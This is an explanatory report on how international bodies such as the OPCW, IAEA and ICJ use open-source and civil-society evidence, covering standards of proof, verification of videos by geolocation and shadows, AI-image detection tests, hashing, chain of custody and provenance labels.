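# Open-source and civil-society evidence in international compliance investigations

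## How outside evidence enters a compliance inquiry

In a compliance inquiry, an international body works out whether a state has broken an agreement, such as one that bans a weapon, restricts what a country does with its uranium, or protects civil aircraft. Governments and the body's own inspectors used to supply nearly all the evidence. Now companies sell satellite images of almost any place on Earth, witnesses post videos of attacks within minutes, and private groups do work that intelligence services used to do. Two of the best known groups are Bellingcat, a collective of online investigators, and Conflict Armament Research, which sends teams to document weapons in war zones. Inquiries under an AI agreement would receive the same kind of evidence, because large data centers are visible from orbit and chips leave trade records.

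International investigators rely on outsiders largely because they can collect only limited evidence themselves. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, notes that investigators often get permission to investigate long after the events, that states refuse them access to the site, and that they rarely hold police powers where the events took place.

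Whether an item such as a video is good evidence depends on how investigators use it. It is a lead if it gives them a reason to look somewhere. It is corroboration if it independently supports a claim that already has another source. It is proof if a conclusion depends on it, so that the conclusion would fail if the item were false. Errors are more serious when an item is used as proof, because they can lead to a false accusation against a state, while a bad lead only wastes some work.

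### From suspicion to response

An inquiry has up to five stages: suspicion, fact-finding, attribution, a legal finding and a response. Many inquiries never get through all of them.

The first stage, suspicion, requires little evidence. The secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must tell its governing council about "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" over a state's compliance, a much lower threshold than believing that a breach occurred. Fact-finding then establishes what happened, and attribution establishes who was responsible. These can be separate mandates, so a team may have the authority to say that an attack involved sarin but not to name the attacker. At the fourth stage, a competent body decides whether to make a finding of noncompliance, meaning that the facts amount to a breach. The response may be a demand, an order to pay reparations,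 sanctions, or a referral to the UN Security Council, or there may be no response.

Establishing facts is different from finding a breach. The first report of the team that the OPCW set up to identify those who used chemical weapons in Syria named the Syrian air force as responsible for three attacks (OPCW, 2020). The report also said that the team had no authority to make a final finding of noncompliance, and left that to the organs in which states vote.

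### Who decides

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether a state has failed to comply.
- The OPCW oversees the ban on chemical weapons, and its Executive Council of 41 states and the Conference of all its members decide questions of noncompliance.
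- UN sanctions panels are small groups of independent experts whom the Secretary-General appoints, and they decide nothing: they report suspected violations to a committee on which all 15 Security Council members sit.
- The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), on which 36 elected states sit, rules on disputes between states over the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation.
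- The International Court of Justice (ICJ), whose 15 judges serve nine-year terms, rules on disputes between states, while the 18 judges of the International Criminal Court try individuals.

Government representatives cast the votes on the IAEA Board, in the OPCW's two organs and on the ICAO Council. They may hold secret intelligence of their own, and they may vote for reasons unrelated to the case file. Judges have to give reasons for their rulings, but those rulings can still be hard to enforce. According to CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules*, the ICJ's judgments bind the parties, but the Court's only means of enforcing them is to report noncompliance to the Security Council.

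### One video, five points of entry

Suppose a truck driver films men unloading blue drums at a warehouse beside a railway line and posts the forty-second clip. The warehouse is in a country that has joined a treaty banning certain chemicals, accepts inspections, and has declared that the building has been empty for years.

The clip can start an inquiry. An analyst at the treaty body sees it, or a private group sends it to her, and a label on one drum appears to show the name of a banned chemical. She does not yet know whether the driver filmed it, or where and when it was filmed, but it is enough of a lead to justify a few days' work and perhaps the purchase of a satellite image.

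If she can match the railway line and the roof to a map, and narrow down the date, she can check the clip against the state's declaration. The IAEA routinely makes this kind of comparison. IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* divides what the agency knows about a state into information from the state itself, the results of the agency's own safeguards work, and everything else. States supply the great majority of this information. Third parties volunteer a very small part, which the agency validates and compares with the rest before acting on it. The agency mostly uses outside material to check the state's own account, and if the two do not match, it questions the state first. In the hypothetical case, the government answers that a tenant was storing detergent. The clip shows that the warehouse was in use but not what was in the drums.

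The clip also helps the body plan an inspection. It shows which door the men used and where they stacked the drums, so inspectors know which room to ask for and where to take swabs. The clip is still only a lead. If it is fake, the inspectors lose a day and the state receives an unnecessary visit, but nobody has reached a false conclusion. The IAEA likewise uses satellite images to prepare visits, as well as to check declarations.

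The driver's clip then becomes part of the evidence. If the swabs contain traces of the banned chemical, the laboratory can tell what was in the room but perhaps not when, and the dated clip helps to fill that gap. As a rule of thumb for corroboration, the UN human rights office (OHCHR), in its guidance for commissions of inquiry, advises investigators to seek agreement from two further independent and reliable sources for any piece of information, or from one if the original is a reliable primary source. Satellite images, videos of known origin and second-hand accounts from experienced non-governmental groups can all count. If four newspapers and a research group all describe the driver's clip, the inquiry still has only one independent source.

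If the state had demolished the warehouse before the inspectors arrived, there would be no swabs, and any conclusion that the drums held a banned chemical would have to rest on the clip. The file would be the same one the driver posted, but it would now matter who filmed it, whether anyone edited it, and whether the label matched the contents. Verifying the video could not settle the last question, because it shows only closed drums.

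Finally, the voting states' delegates draw on the clip as well as the inspectors' report. Most of them saw the clip months earlier on the news, with a private group's arrows and captions drawn over it, and one ambassador plays it again during the debate. The fact-finding body may have given the clip little or no weight, but it cannot make the delegates do the same. This is the one point of entry over which investigators have almost no control.

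### Open-source information and civil-society evidence

Open-source information is information that anyone can lawfully obtain by observation, request or purchase. Civil-society evidence is evidence that non-governmental groups gather, whether from open sources or from their own fieldwork and interviews. An item can be either, both or neither, because the first term depends on who can obtain it and the second on who gathered it. People often use "open-source" more loosely, for anything that a government did not produce.

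A commercial satellite image is open-source information whether the buyer is a ministry, the IAEA or a research group, because anyone with the money can buy it. If a research group publishes an analysis of the image, that analysis is civil-society evidence based on an open source. A state that disputes the analysis can buy the same image and examine it.

When a field investigator photographs the serial number on a captured rifle, her photograph is civil-society evidence but not yet open-source information. The soldiers who held the rifle let her see it, and a member of the public could not have walked in and seen it too. If her organization later publishes the photograph, anyone can look at it, but they still can't examine the rifle. They have to trust her account of where the weapon was and who had it, or find the weapon again. Her notes on these points therefore matter much more than the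 satellite buyer's receipt.

Some sources are harder to classify as open or closed. The *Berkeley Protocol* treats a paid database as open if any member of the public can subscribe, and as closed if it admits only certain groups, such as police officers. Watching a stranger's public video is open-source work, but messaging the stranger to ask where he was standing is not. The protocol counts hacked and leaked files as technically open once they are public, but warns that law or ethics may restrict their use. This report's stricter definition, which requires that anyone can obtain the material lawfully, would exclude some of them.

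### How sure a body has to be

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty a body needs before it states a conclusion. Four standards matter here, listed from least to most strict.

Fact-finding bodies usually apply the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". The OPCW's Syria investigators required a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with other information, that "would allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved. They considered this similar to reasonable suspicion. The standard does not require the conclusion to be more likely than any other.

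The "balance of probabilities" standard requires a claim to be more likely true than false. OHCHR found that fact-finding missions use it less often, though the 2011 commission on Libya adopted it. These labels are applied loosely. OHCHR also puts the 2010 mission on the Israeli interception of an aid flotilla under this heading, but that mission said all its members should have "felt sure of their conclusions", which sounds much stricter than more likely than not.

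A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Aksenova and Bergsmo contrast this standard with those of fact-finding missions, which pursue the aims in their mandates and do not decide criminal guilt.

For the gravest accusations against states, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) requires evidence that is "fully conclusive". In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), it applied this standard both to whether genocide took place and to whether the accused state was responsible. For the lesser charges of failing to prevent or punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. "Fully conclusive" is probably no higher than the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) puts that standard, meaning near-certainty, at the top of the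 scale. The safest reading is that the two are roughly equal, with the criminal standard applying to individuals and "fully conclusive" to states.

The same evidence can therefore be sufficient for one body and insufficient for another without either making a mistake. Standards can differ even within a single court. The International Criminal Court issues an arrest warrant on reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime, but convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a case with enough evidence for an arrest may properly end in an acquittal.

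A file can also meet the standard of proof on one question and fail on the next, because each stage of an inquiry adds something to prove. In the warehouse example, investigators might be 80 percent sure that the drums held a banned chemical, 80 percent sure that, if so, the army put them there, and 80 percent sure that, if the army did, the government ordered it. The probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, which barely meets the balance of probabilities and falls far short of the criminal standard. Fact-finding bodies do not usually put numbers on their confidence, but the same arithmetic applies to them. The OPCW's investigators faced a similar problem in Syria. They had reasonable grounds to name the air force, but could not establish to the same standard the specific chain of command behind the orders.

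Similarly, in the Bosnian case, the Court found fully conclusive evidence that Bosnian Muslims had suffered systematic beatings, rape and torture. But except for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, it did not find conclusive proof that the perpetrators intended to destroy the group, which genocide requires. More evidence of the beatings would not have proved that intent. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) criticizes the Court for allowing so little flexibility when evidence of intent is so hard to get.

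The International Court of Justice's (ICJ) November 2026 judgment on Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, shows that outside material can contribute to a case that meets even the Court's "fully conclusive" standard of proof. A UN fact-finding mission had used open-source information alongside first-hand sources, working to the standard of reasonable grounds. The Gambia then relied on the mission's reports when it took Myanmar to the ICJ, and the Court's judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), discusses them in a separate part of its section on proof. The Court could not simply adopt the mission's conclusions, because it kept its stricter standard, as Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains. Where the Court infers intent from conduct, genocidal intent must also be the only reasonable inference. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar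 committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) adds that a military aim does not rule out genocidal intent, since a state can have both.

Nine judges found that Myanmar had committed genocide, and six dissented. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) notes that this was the Court's first genocide finding against a state. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment and the joint dissent, the six had no doubt that Myanmar's forces committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the army's conduct, and one such explanation is enough to defeat the charge under the "only reasonable inference" test.

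## Verifying photographs, videos and social-media posts

Verifying a photograph, video or post means checking whether it shows what the person who posted it claims. Investigators look for the earliest upload, assess the uploader, work out where and when the scene was recorded, identify the objects in it, and seek independent corroboration. They don't follow a strict order, because they often return to an earlier step when they discover something new. The truck driver's clip of blue drums at a warehouse would go through all these steps.

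### The earliest upload and the uploader

Investigators first search for older copies, usually by running still frames through an image search engine. This catches real footage reused from another time or place. Exposing the Invisible, an online guide to investigation, mentions several old drone videos that recirculated within one month of the war in Ukraine. If a witness says he filmed a video last week but it appears in a two-year-old post, his account is false.

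Failing to find an older copy of a clip proves much less than finding one. The platform may have deleted an older copy, or people may have shared the clip by email and in private groups before anyone posted it publicly. OHCHR therefore prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online".

The uploader's other posts may show whether he was in the country when the clip was filmed, and his affiliations and sources of money may show whether he had a reason to deceive. The file's metadata may record the camera and the time of filming, but platforms often strip it out when they convert an upload. None of this proves whether the clip is genuine, since honest people repost false material and propagandists post real videos. A clip from an anonymous uploader may still be usable, because investigators can often authenticate it in other ways.

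### Where: geolocation

Geolocation means matching features visible in a photograph or video to maps or satellite images. In an example from the Verification Handbook, an investigator sketched the street layout from a video of people walking through a town, then found the same pattern in satellite imagery. In the driver's clip, an investigator could match a railway line, a roof, and the distance between them.

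A match on several features in the same arrangement is strong evidence of where an image was taken, because few places share that arrangement. A single feature can mislead. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* describes how Bellingcat and others tried to locate a military base from a barely visible tower in the background of a video. They went through a list of more than 150 Ukrainian television towers and found no similar landscape, apparently because it was a radio tower.

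Even a perfect geolocation match establishes only which place a picture shows, not when it was taken or whether anything was added or removed. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test collection for AI-image detectors, includes an edited photograph that someone submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. The editor had removed two parked vehicles and left most of the scene unchanged, so an inspector could have geolocated the picture correctly and still missed the deception.

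### When: shadows and other clues

If the location and date are known, the length of a shadow gives the time of day. On flat ground,

tan(sun elevation) = object height / shadow length

Suppose a 10 m pole beside the warehouse casts a 17.3 m shadow. The tangent of the sun's elevation is 10 / 17.3, or 0.578, so the sun is about 30 degrees above the horizon. It reaches that elevation twice that day, once in the morning and once in the afternoon. The shadow points roughly west in the morning and roughly east in the afternoon, so investigators can use its direction to tell which time is correct. They need only the ratio of the pole's height to its shadow's length, not the pole's true height.

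When investigators estimate the time of day from a shadow's length, the object and its shadow should be roughly at right angles to the camera, and the lens should not distort the picture much. Under good conditions the method works well. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) estimated 09:37 for one of its author's own photographs, which the camera had recorded at 09:43. It also analyzed a video still from Yemen in which a man's shadow was 1.74 times his height, which gave 16:14. The ratio would have been 1.51 fifteen minutes earlier and 2.02 fifteen minutes later. The article recommends reporting a window of time instead of an exact minute.

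Those ratios correspond to a sun that sinks about 3.6 degrees in 15 minutes. If an analyst measures the pole's shadow 10 percent too long, the sun's calculated height is 27.7 degrees, which puts the time off by about ten minutes. The same mistake causes a much larger error in the time around midday, when the sun's height changes slowly. In the example in Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2*, the sun's height changed by 10 degrees between 8:30 and 9:30 but by only 1 degree between 12:30 and 13:30. The analyst had measured 44 degrees on a day when the sun never rose above 39, so he used the sun's compass direction to find the time.

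Shadows are much weaker evidence of the date than of the time of day. The sun follows nearly the same path on 1 May as on 12 August, so a pole would cast nearly the same shadow at the same hour on both days. Shadows can show that a claimed time is wrong, but even if they fit, the clip could still come from another day or year. At night or under cloud there is no usable shadow, and investigators have to compare small details with dated pictures of the same place, as Bellingcat's *Chronolocation* (2023) explains.

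### What the object is

Investigators can take some measurements from video. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus, and a video showed UN inspectors holding a tape measure near one of them. Higgins, in *Piecing together open source evidence from the Syrian Sarin attacks*, describes copying the image of the tape across the rocket in a still frame. The rocket was 140 mm wide, which matched a known model, the M14. For another type of rocket, investigators used a video of both launch and impact to time the gap between the flash and the sound of the explosion. They calculated a range of about 2 km, which corresponds to a delay of roughly six seconds.

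Identifying a weapon narrows down who could have used it, but doesn't show who fired it. Its contents are even harder to identify. According to Higgins, footage of the victims could not establish which chemical had poisoned them, or rule out a conventional strike on a chemical store. Reference works listed a sarin warhead as one possibility for the M14, but only the inspectors could confirm the use of sarin.

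### Why corroboration has to be independent

The value of a second source can be put as a formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely investigators are to see an item if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose they start at even odds, 1 to 1, that the drums arrived on 3 May, and the driver's clip has a ratio of 5. The odds rise to 5 to 1, or about 83 percent. If a shopkeeper independently filmed the same delivery and her video also has a ratio of 5, the odds become 25 to 1, or about 96 percent. But if she only reposted the driver's clip, her post is equally likely whether the claim is true or false once that clip exists, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 5 to 1.

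Partial dependence between sources is harder to spot than a repost. Two soldiers may film the same scene on separate phones, but if their press office chose both videos, the second adds less corroboration than it seems to.

Investigators can use a photograph's location and shadows to calculate when it was taken. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* does the reverse. It uses a date, a time and a shadow ratio to draw a circle of possible locations on a world map, with a 20 percent error band. An investigator who used the location to calculate the time can't then enter that time into the tool and count the result as confirmation of the location.

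### Detecting AI-generated images and video

A search for older copies will not expose a newly generated fake, and a fake made from a real photograph may show the right place with the right shadows. Recent tests suggest that neither human judgement by eye nor detection software is reliable enough to decide a case.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real, covering scenery, historical footage and film. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, asked an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to judge silent five-second clips of one person speaking. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars and receipts. They had 136 lay people judge 20 images each and four general-purpose AI models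 judge all 1,400. Yu and colleagues gathered 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects, and tested 24 detectors on them.

| Test | Who or what judged | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 lay viewers, video | 57% | 36% |
| Shykula and colleagues | About 118 students, video | 53% | 24% |
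| Tan and colleagues | 136 lay people, photographs | 65% | 36% |
| Tan and colleagues | Four AI models on average, photographs | 44% | 0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Ten visual detectors on average, images | 28% | 12% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best of the 24, images | 60% | 1.6% |

The people in these tests had only the picture and could not look for older copies or check a location, so the figures are a poor guide to how trained investigators perform when they do the whole procedure. They do show that looking real is weak evidence that a clip is real. The students called 76 percent of real clips real, but also 47 percent of fake ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.6, so if a clip has a 50 percent chance of being real, a student's judgment that it is real raises the chance to only about 62 percent.

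Fakes from the best image generators are much harder to spot than the average fake. Participants in the study by Tan and colleagues spotted 93 percent of the fakes from the easiest of six generators, but only 48.5 percent of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The four AI models caught an average of 5.9 percent of the Gemini fakes.

Detectors also become outdated quickly. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors with a score that measures how often a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50 percent is chance. The nine scored between 44 and 70 percent. One that had scored 94 percent on an earlier collection of face swaps and similar fakes scored only 50. All nine were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, which explains part of the failure. Retraining the best one on clips from one recent generator raised its average score on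 the scenarios held back for testing from 76 to 82 percent, but retraining it on clips from another lowered the score.

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, tested 35 image detectors and found that even mild processing sharply reduced their performance, largely because they began to flag genuine images. This matters for compliance inquiries because social-media platforms routinely compress and resize uploads.

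Detectors tend to fail on the same images, which limits the benefit of running several. Yu and colleagues found that, for 37 percent of the fakes, at least three quarters of their detectors classified the image as real. The general-purpose models also seem to rely partly on text around the picture. Cropping out this text from the 126 fakes that had it cut Gemini-3.8-Flash's detection rate from 78 to 60 percent and GPT-5.6-sol's from 62 to 34 percent. If a model flags an image because of a caption or watermark, its result depends on information somebody else supplied, so investigators shouldn't count it as a second source. Human reviewers may complement software better, because Tan and colleagues found that people's errors were largely uncorrelated with those of the AI models.

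### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

Rejecting real evidence can be just as damaging as accepting fakes, because it benefits a state accused of a breach. Viewers in the test by Sarfraz and colleagues recognized real footage of natural scenery as real only about 48 percent of the time. Participants in the study by Tan and colleagues rejected 51 percent of the genuine receipts and lists.

When fakes are rare, even a detector with few false alarms can flag more genuine images than fake ones. If 100 of 10,000 submitted images were fake and Gemini-3.8-Flash performed as it did in the test, it would flag 60 of the fakes and about 155 genuine photographs. A flag therefore justifies examining an image more closely but not discarding it.

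Fakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine footage. After the suspected chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, people shared footage as "proof" that rescue workers had staged such attacks. The footage came from *Revolution Man*, a fiction film that the Syrian culture ministry had funded. Amnesty International's *How open source evidence took a lead role* describes a wider pattern in which false images appear after an attack and the Syrian government uses them to discredit verified images.

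Investigators can best answer a general claim of fakery by publishing their verification steps, so that a critic has to identify the one that fails. Footage of the same event from several independent people also helps, because a forger would have to make the damage, smoke and shadows agree from every angle. Hash values and provenance labels can help show that a file is unaltered, but they cannot rule out that the scene was staged.

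### What nobody films or posts

Investigators can only verify material they can find. A witness needs a phone, a connection and some confidence that posting is safe, so far more video comes from busy city streets than from closed military bases. What people film also depends on their purposes. In Damascus, opposition groups filmed the rocket remains and the victims, while ANNA News, a Russian-language channel embedded with government troops, filmed the army's advance. Higgins needed footage from both sides to map which areas the government held.

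Search results add further bias. In an example from OHCHR, an investigator who searches for information on rape will mostly find reports of attacks outside marriage on women of reproductive age, and may find hardly anything about rape within marriage or sexual violence against men, boys and older women. Platforms also remove some of what people post, and graphic footage, which can be among the most valuable evidence of a crime, is among the most likely to be removed.

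Investigators can reduce these gaps by searching in every relevant language, learning local slang and coded terms, consulting people who know the communities involved, and looking for material that would clear the accused as well as incriminate them. If footage is likely to disappear, they should save it without waiting to finish verifying it. But even a wider search finds only what somebody posted. Amnesty International turned to online material because Syria kept refusing it access, but such material is rarely the main basis of its research, and the organization still relies on interviews with victims and witnesses.

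Coverage bias matters most when investigators draw conclusions from a lack of footage. If a large explosion in a city has a 95 percent chance of appearing on video, and no video appears, the odds that it happened fall by a factor of 20. If the chance is only 5 percent, as it might be at a remote base, the lack of video lowers the odds by just 5 percent.

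## Preserving digital evidence and documenting its custody

Even a verified video is of little use to an inquiry if it disappears before anyone saves it. Platforms remove posts, especially graphic ones, and users delete or edit their own. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) identified 75 realistic fakes on four platforms and found that four were gone two to four weeks later. Far more footage can disappear during an inquiry, which often lasts for years.

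Investigators save their own copy of digital evidence and record who holds it, when, and what they do to it. This record, called the chain of custody, allows someone who was not involved to check, years later, that the file in court is the one the investigator saved.

### From a web page to a case file

Suppose an analyst at the treaty body decides to keep the truck driver's clip of the blue drums. She first notes why it seems relevant, because OHCHR advises investigators not to collect more than they need, partly to protect people's privacy.

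She then captures the whole page, since the video alone doesn't show where it came from. OHCHR's minimum for evidence in court is the web address, the page's source code, and an image of the full page with the date and time. She should also save the video file, any metadata such as the upload time and the uploader's user ID, and relevant comments. Her notes should give her name, her computer's IP address and the time of capture, which will be wrong if her computer's clock is wrong. If she skips all this and the driver deletes his account, she may be unable to show who posted the clip or when.

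Next she computes a hash value, a short string that changes if the file changes, and writes it in the record. If she waits a week, the hash cannot show whether anyone altered the file during that week.

The investigator stores the original as a read-only file and makes a working copy, ideally on a separate system. Analysts crop and brighten frames and draw arrows on them, and if they had only the original, they would be altering the evidence. Losing access to the original can also damage a case. The Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence* lists *Ciorap v. Moldova (No. 5)* among cases in which the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair. The national authorities had failed to obtain the original video of alleged ill-treatment and used an incomplete copy that someone might have manipulated.

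After hashing a file, the investigator logs each time anyone opens, copies or moves it. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* recommends recording where the item was at every point up to the trial, who handled it and why. If the hash stops matching, a complete log narrows down when the file changed and which of the people with access had it at the time.

When the treaty body transfers the clip to a court, both sides should compute its hash and confirm that the results match. Otherwise, if the court later finds the file damaged, neither side can tell whether the damage happened before or after the transfer.

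The last step is disclosure, when the accused state or person receives the evidence and its custody record. OHCHR advises investigators to separate confidential details of their sources and methods from the information they must disclose. If the analyst wrote the driver's name in the same log as the hash values, the body may have to choose between exposing the driver and withholding the log.

According to The Engine Room, a court may admit material such as a video without a perfect chain of custody, but judges give it more weight if the chain is strong.

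### What a matching hash proves

SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters called a hash. Changing a single pixel in a video clip produces a completely different hash. There are 2^256 possible hashes, or about 10^77, so two different files will almost never share one by accident. If the clip's hash today matches the one recorded on the day of capture, the file is the same, bit for bit.

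The matching hash doesn't show that the clip was authentic when it was captured. The hash would still match if the driver had cut ten seconds from the clip before posting it, or if the men had staged the delivery for the camera.

The recorded hash also needs protection, because someone who can alter both the file and the log could replace the video and enter a matching hash. The analyst can guard against this by sending the hash to an outside body on the day of capture, or by publishing it, which does not reveal what is in the video.

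A hash mismatch does not prove tampering. Platforms convert uploads to their own formats, so copies of one clip from two platforms will usually have different hashes even though they show the same scene. OHCHR advises using the currently accepted hashing standard, which rules out older methods such as MD5. Researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash.

Investigators can also use hashes to find files that have decayed in storage. OHCHR relays IT specialists' usual advice to keep at least three copies, on two types of storage, with one copy in another place. It also suggests regularly checking the hashes of a random sample. Suppose 1 percent of an archive's 100,000 files are damaged. A random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one damaged file. If only ten files are damaged, the chance is about 3 percent. Sampling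 is a good test of the storage system, but investigators should check every file that a case depends on.

### Custody of a soil sample and of a video

Custody of a soil sample begins at the site, where an inspector seals the soil in a numbered container and records the place and time. Everyone who later takes the container signs for it. A video from social media usually enters custody only after publication, so when an analyst captures a clip that a driver posted, her record doesn't cover the time he held it on his phone, any edits he made before uploading it, or the platform's compression.

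A gap at the start of the custody record would do more harm to the soil sample than to the clip. Soil from a warehouse yard may look like soil from anywhere else, so if nobody recorded where the inspector took it, investigators cannot link a laboratory result to the warehouse. They can geolocate the clip without knowing who held the file. They can also make any number of identical copies for other experts, while laboratory tests use up soil.

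Investigators can sometimes fill the gap by finding the driver and asking for the original file. The file may contain metadata that the platform removed, and the driver can explain what he filmed and whether he cut anything. The record then extends back to the moment of filming, but it depends partly on his account.

### The Berkeley Protocol and other guidance

Most of the steps above come from the *Berkeley Protocol*. It grew out of meetings with lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists that the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school began holding in 2009. The center and OHCHR held more than 150 consultations and drew on a working group from the International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutor's office. They released an advance version in 2020, and the OHCHR edition in the UN's digital library is dated 2022.

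The protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. It does not recommend particular software, so that its advice remains usable as tools change.

The protocol is guidance, so no court has to reject a video because an investigator departed from it. Its main practical value is probably as a checklist. Lawyers can question investigators about skipped steps, and following the protocol prepares investigators to answer.

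Eurojust's *Documenting International Crimes and Human Rights Violations for Criminal Accountability Purposes* (2022) is for civil-society organizations whose material may end up in court. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, wrote it with the ICC prosecutor's office. Riehle's *Publication of Guidelines Documenting International Crimes* (2022) notes that an EU network of war-crimes investigators and prosecutors also helped write it. The guidelines consist largely of "do's and don'ts", including warnings about well-meant work that could harm a later prosecution.

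The *Leiden Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022) are mainly for lawyers. They are based on selected judgments and case documents of international criminal courts, and the research for them ended in December 2021. They expressly do not claim to describe current best practice, so they are a better source on how judges had treated digital evidence up to that date than on how to preserve a video now.

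### Two preservation systems

The Syrian Archive preserves material that people have already published. Syrian activists started it in 2014, and it is now part of Mnemonic, a Berlin-based non-profit that runs similar archives for other conflicts. The archive follows the accounts of witnesses, local media and rescue groups, downloads their posts and the accompanying information, and computes hashes. Staff then catalog the videos by place, date and type of incident, and verify some of them for investigations. Hadi Al Khatib, a member of the archive, took part in one of the workshops behind the *Berkeley Protocol*.

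In 2017, after YouTube began using new software to find extremist videos, it removed many videos and channels that documented the Syrian war. The archive could still supply copies of what it had already downloaded, but it could not recover footage it had never saved. Its copies also have any defects the platform introduced, such as compression or missing metadata.

The eyeWitness to Atrocities app, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, starts the custody record at the moment of filming. The app logs the time, the phone's GPS position, and nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks, which can be used to check the GPS reading. It computes a hash of the footage and stores the footage encrypted, outside the phone's photo gallery. Users can't edit this version, which they upload to a server that the organization controls. They can still share a copy elsewhere, but investigators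 can work from the version on the server.

If the truck driver had used eyeWitness, the treaty body would have had good evidence of where and when he filmed the drums, and that nobody had edited the clip. The app could not rule out a staged delivery. The driver would also have had to install it before he saw anything worth filming, which few passers-by will have done. In a compliance inquiry, the app is therefore more useful to trained local monitors than to passers-by, while archives of public posts cover events that nobody expected.

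### Provenance labels

A provenance label attaches a similar record to ordinary media files. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, Sony and Nikon. A camera, AI image generator or editing program writes statements, called Content Credentials, about who or what made the file, when, where, and with what edits. It then signs the statements cryptographically, which makes later changes to them detectable.

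Like a hash, the signature cannot show that the scene is real. It also cannot reveal an unrecorded edit, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). An investigator's hash covers every bit of a file, but according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA check ignores changes in certain parts, called the exclusion range.

Videos often lose their provenance labels when they are uploaded to social media. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with one clip from OpenAI's video generator, Sora. All eight platforms stripped the clip's Content Credentials, and only YouTube told viewers that it was synthetic, in a description they had to click to open.

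In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded images and videos from ten AI tools to four platforms. Of the 17 files, 15 carried a machine-readable sign of their origin. The platforms added a visible label to 36 of 59 uploads:

| Platform | Uploads labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

These figures measure how often platforms told viewers about a file's origin, not how often they kept its credentials. A platform can read a file's credentials, display a label and then delete the credentials. In the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues were able to download, most of the original markers were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could still detect. Google's tool checks for an invisible watermark in the picture itself, which survives more processing than attached metadata. TikTok also added its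 own credentials to record its AI label, so a signed record in a downloaded file may describe only what the platform did and contain no information about the camera.

Platforms' performance also varies between tests. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news media standards body IPTC, summarizes a March 2026 test by the publication Indicator in which YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Six months later, YouTube missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. Both tests were small and, like The Washington Post's, used AI-generated files. Platforms would probably strip a camera's credentials too, but none of the three tests covered this.

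Investigators learn almost nothing from the absence of credentials on a social media clip. Credentials that are present still deserve some suspicion, because a forger can remove the real ones, alter the content and sign it again (*Media Integrity and Authentication*, 2026). Credentials are most useful when the person who filmed an event hands over the original file directly, because no platform has processed it.

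### The burden on volunteers and the danger to sources

Detailed standards could exclude the volunteers who save much of this material. Free software can capture a page and compute a hash in minutes, but looking after the files for years is much harder. OHCHR accepts that most organizations would struggle to build their own systems, and warns that free tools may become obsolete or sell users' data. Even institutions don't keep everything online. According to Nuremberg Academy's *E Procedure Cluster A plus B Guidelines and Manuals*, the academy created a Digital Evidence Database in 2020 and 2021, but the database was closed throughout 2024. Volunteers are often better off giving a well-documented copy to a larger archive.

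One reply to this objection is that the organizations wanted clearer rules. The ICC describes the guidelines for civil society as a response to requests from many groups. This is some evidence that the guidelines help, but groups that ask prosecutors for advice are probably better organized than small groups of volunteers.

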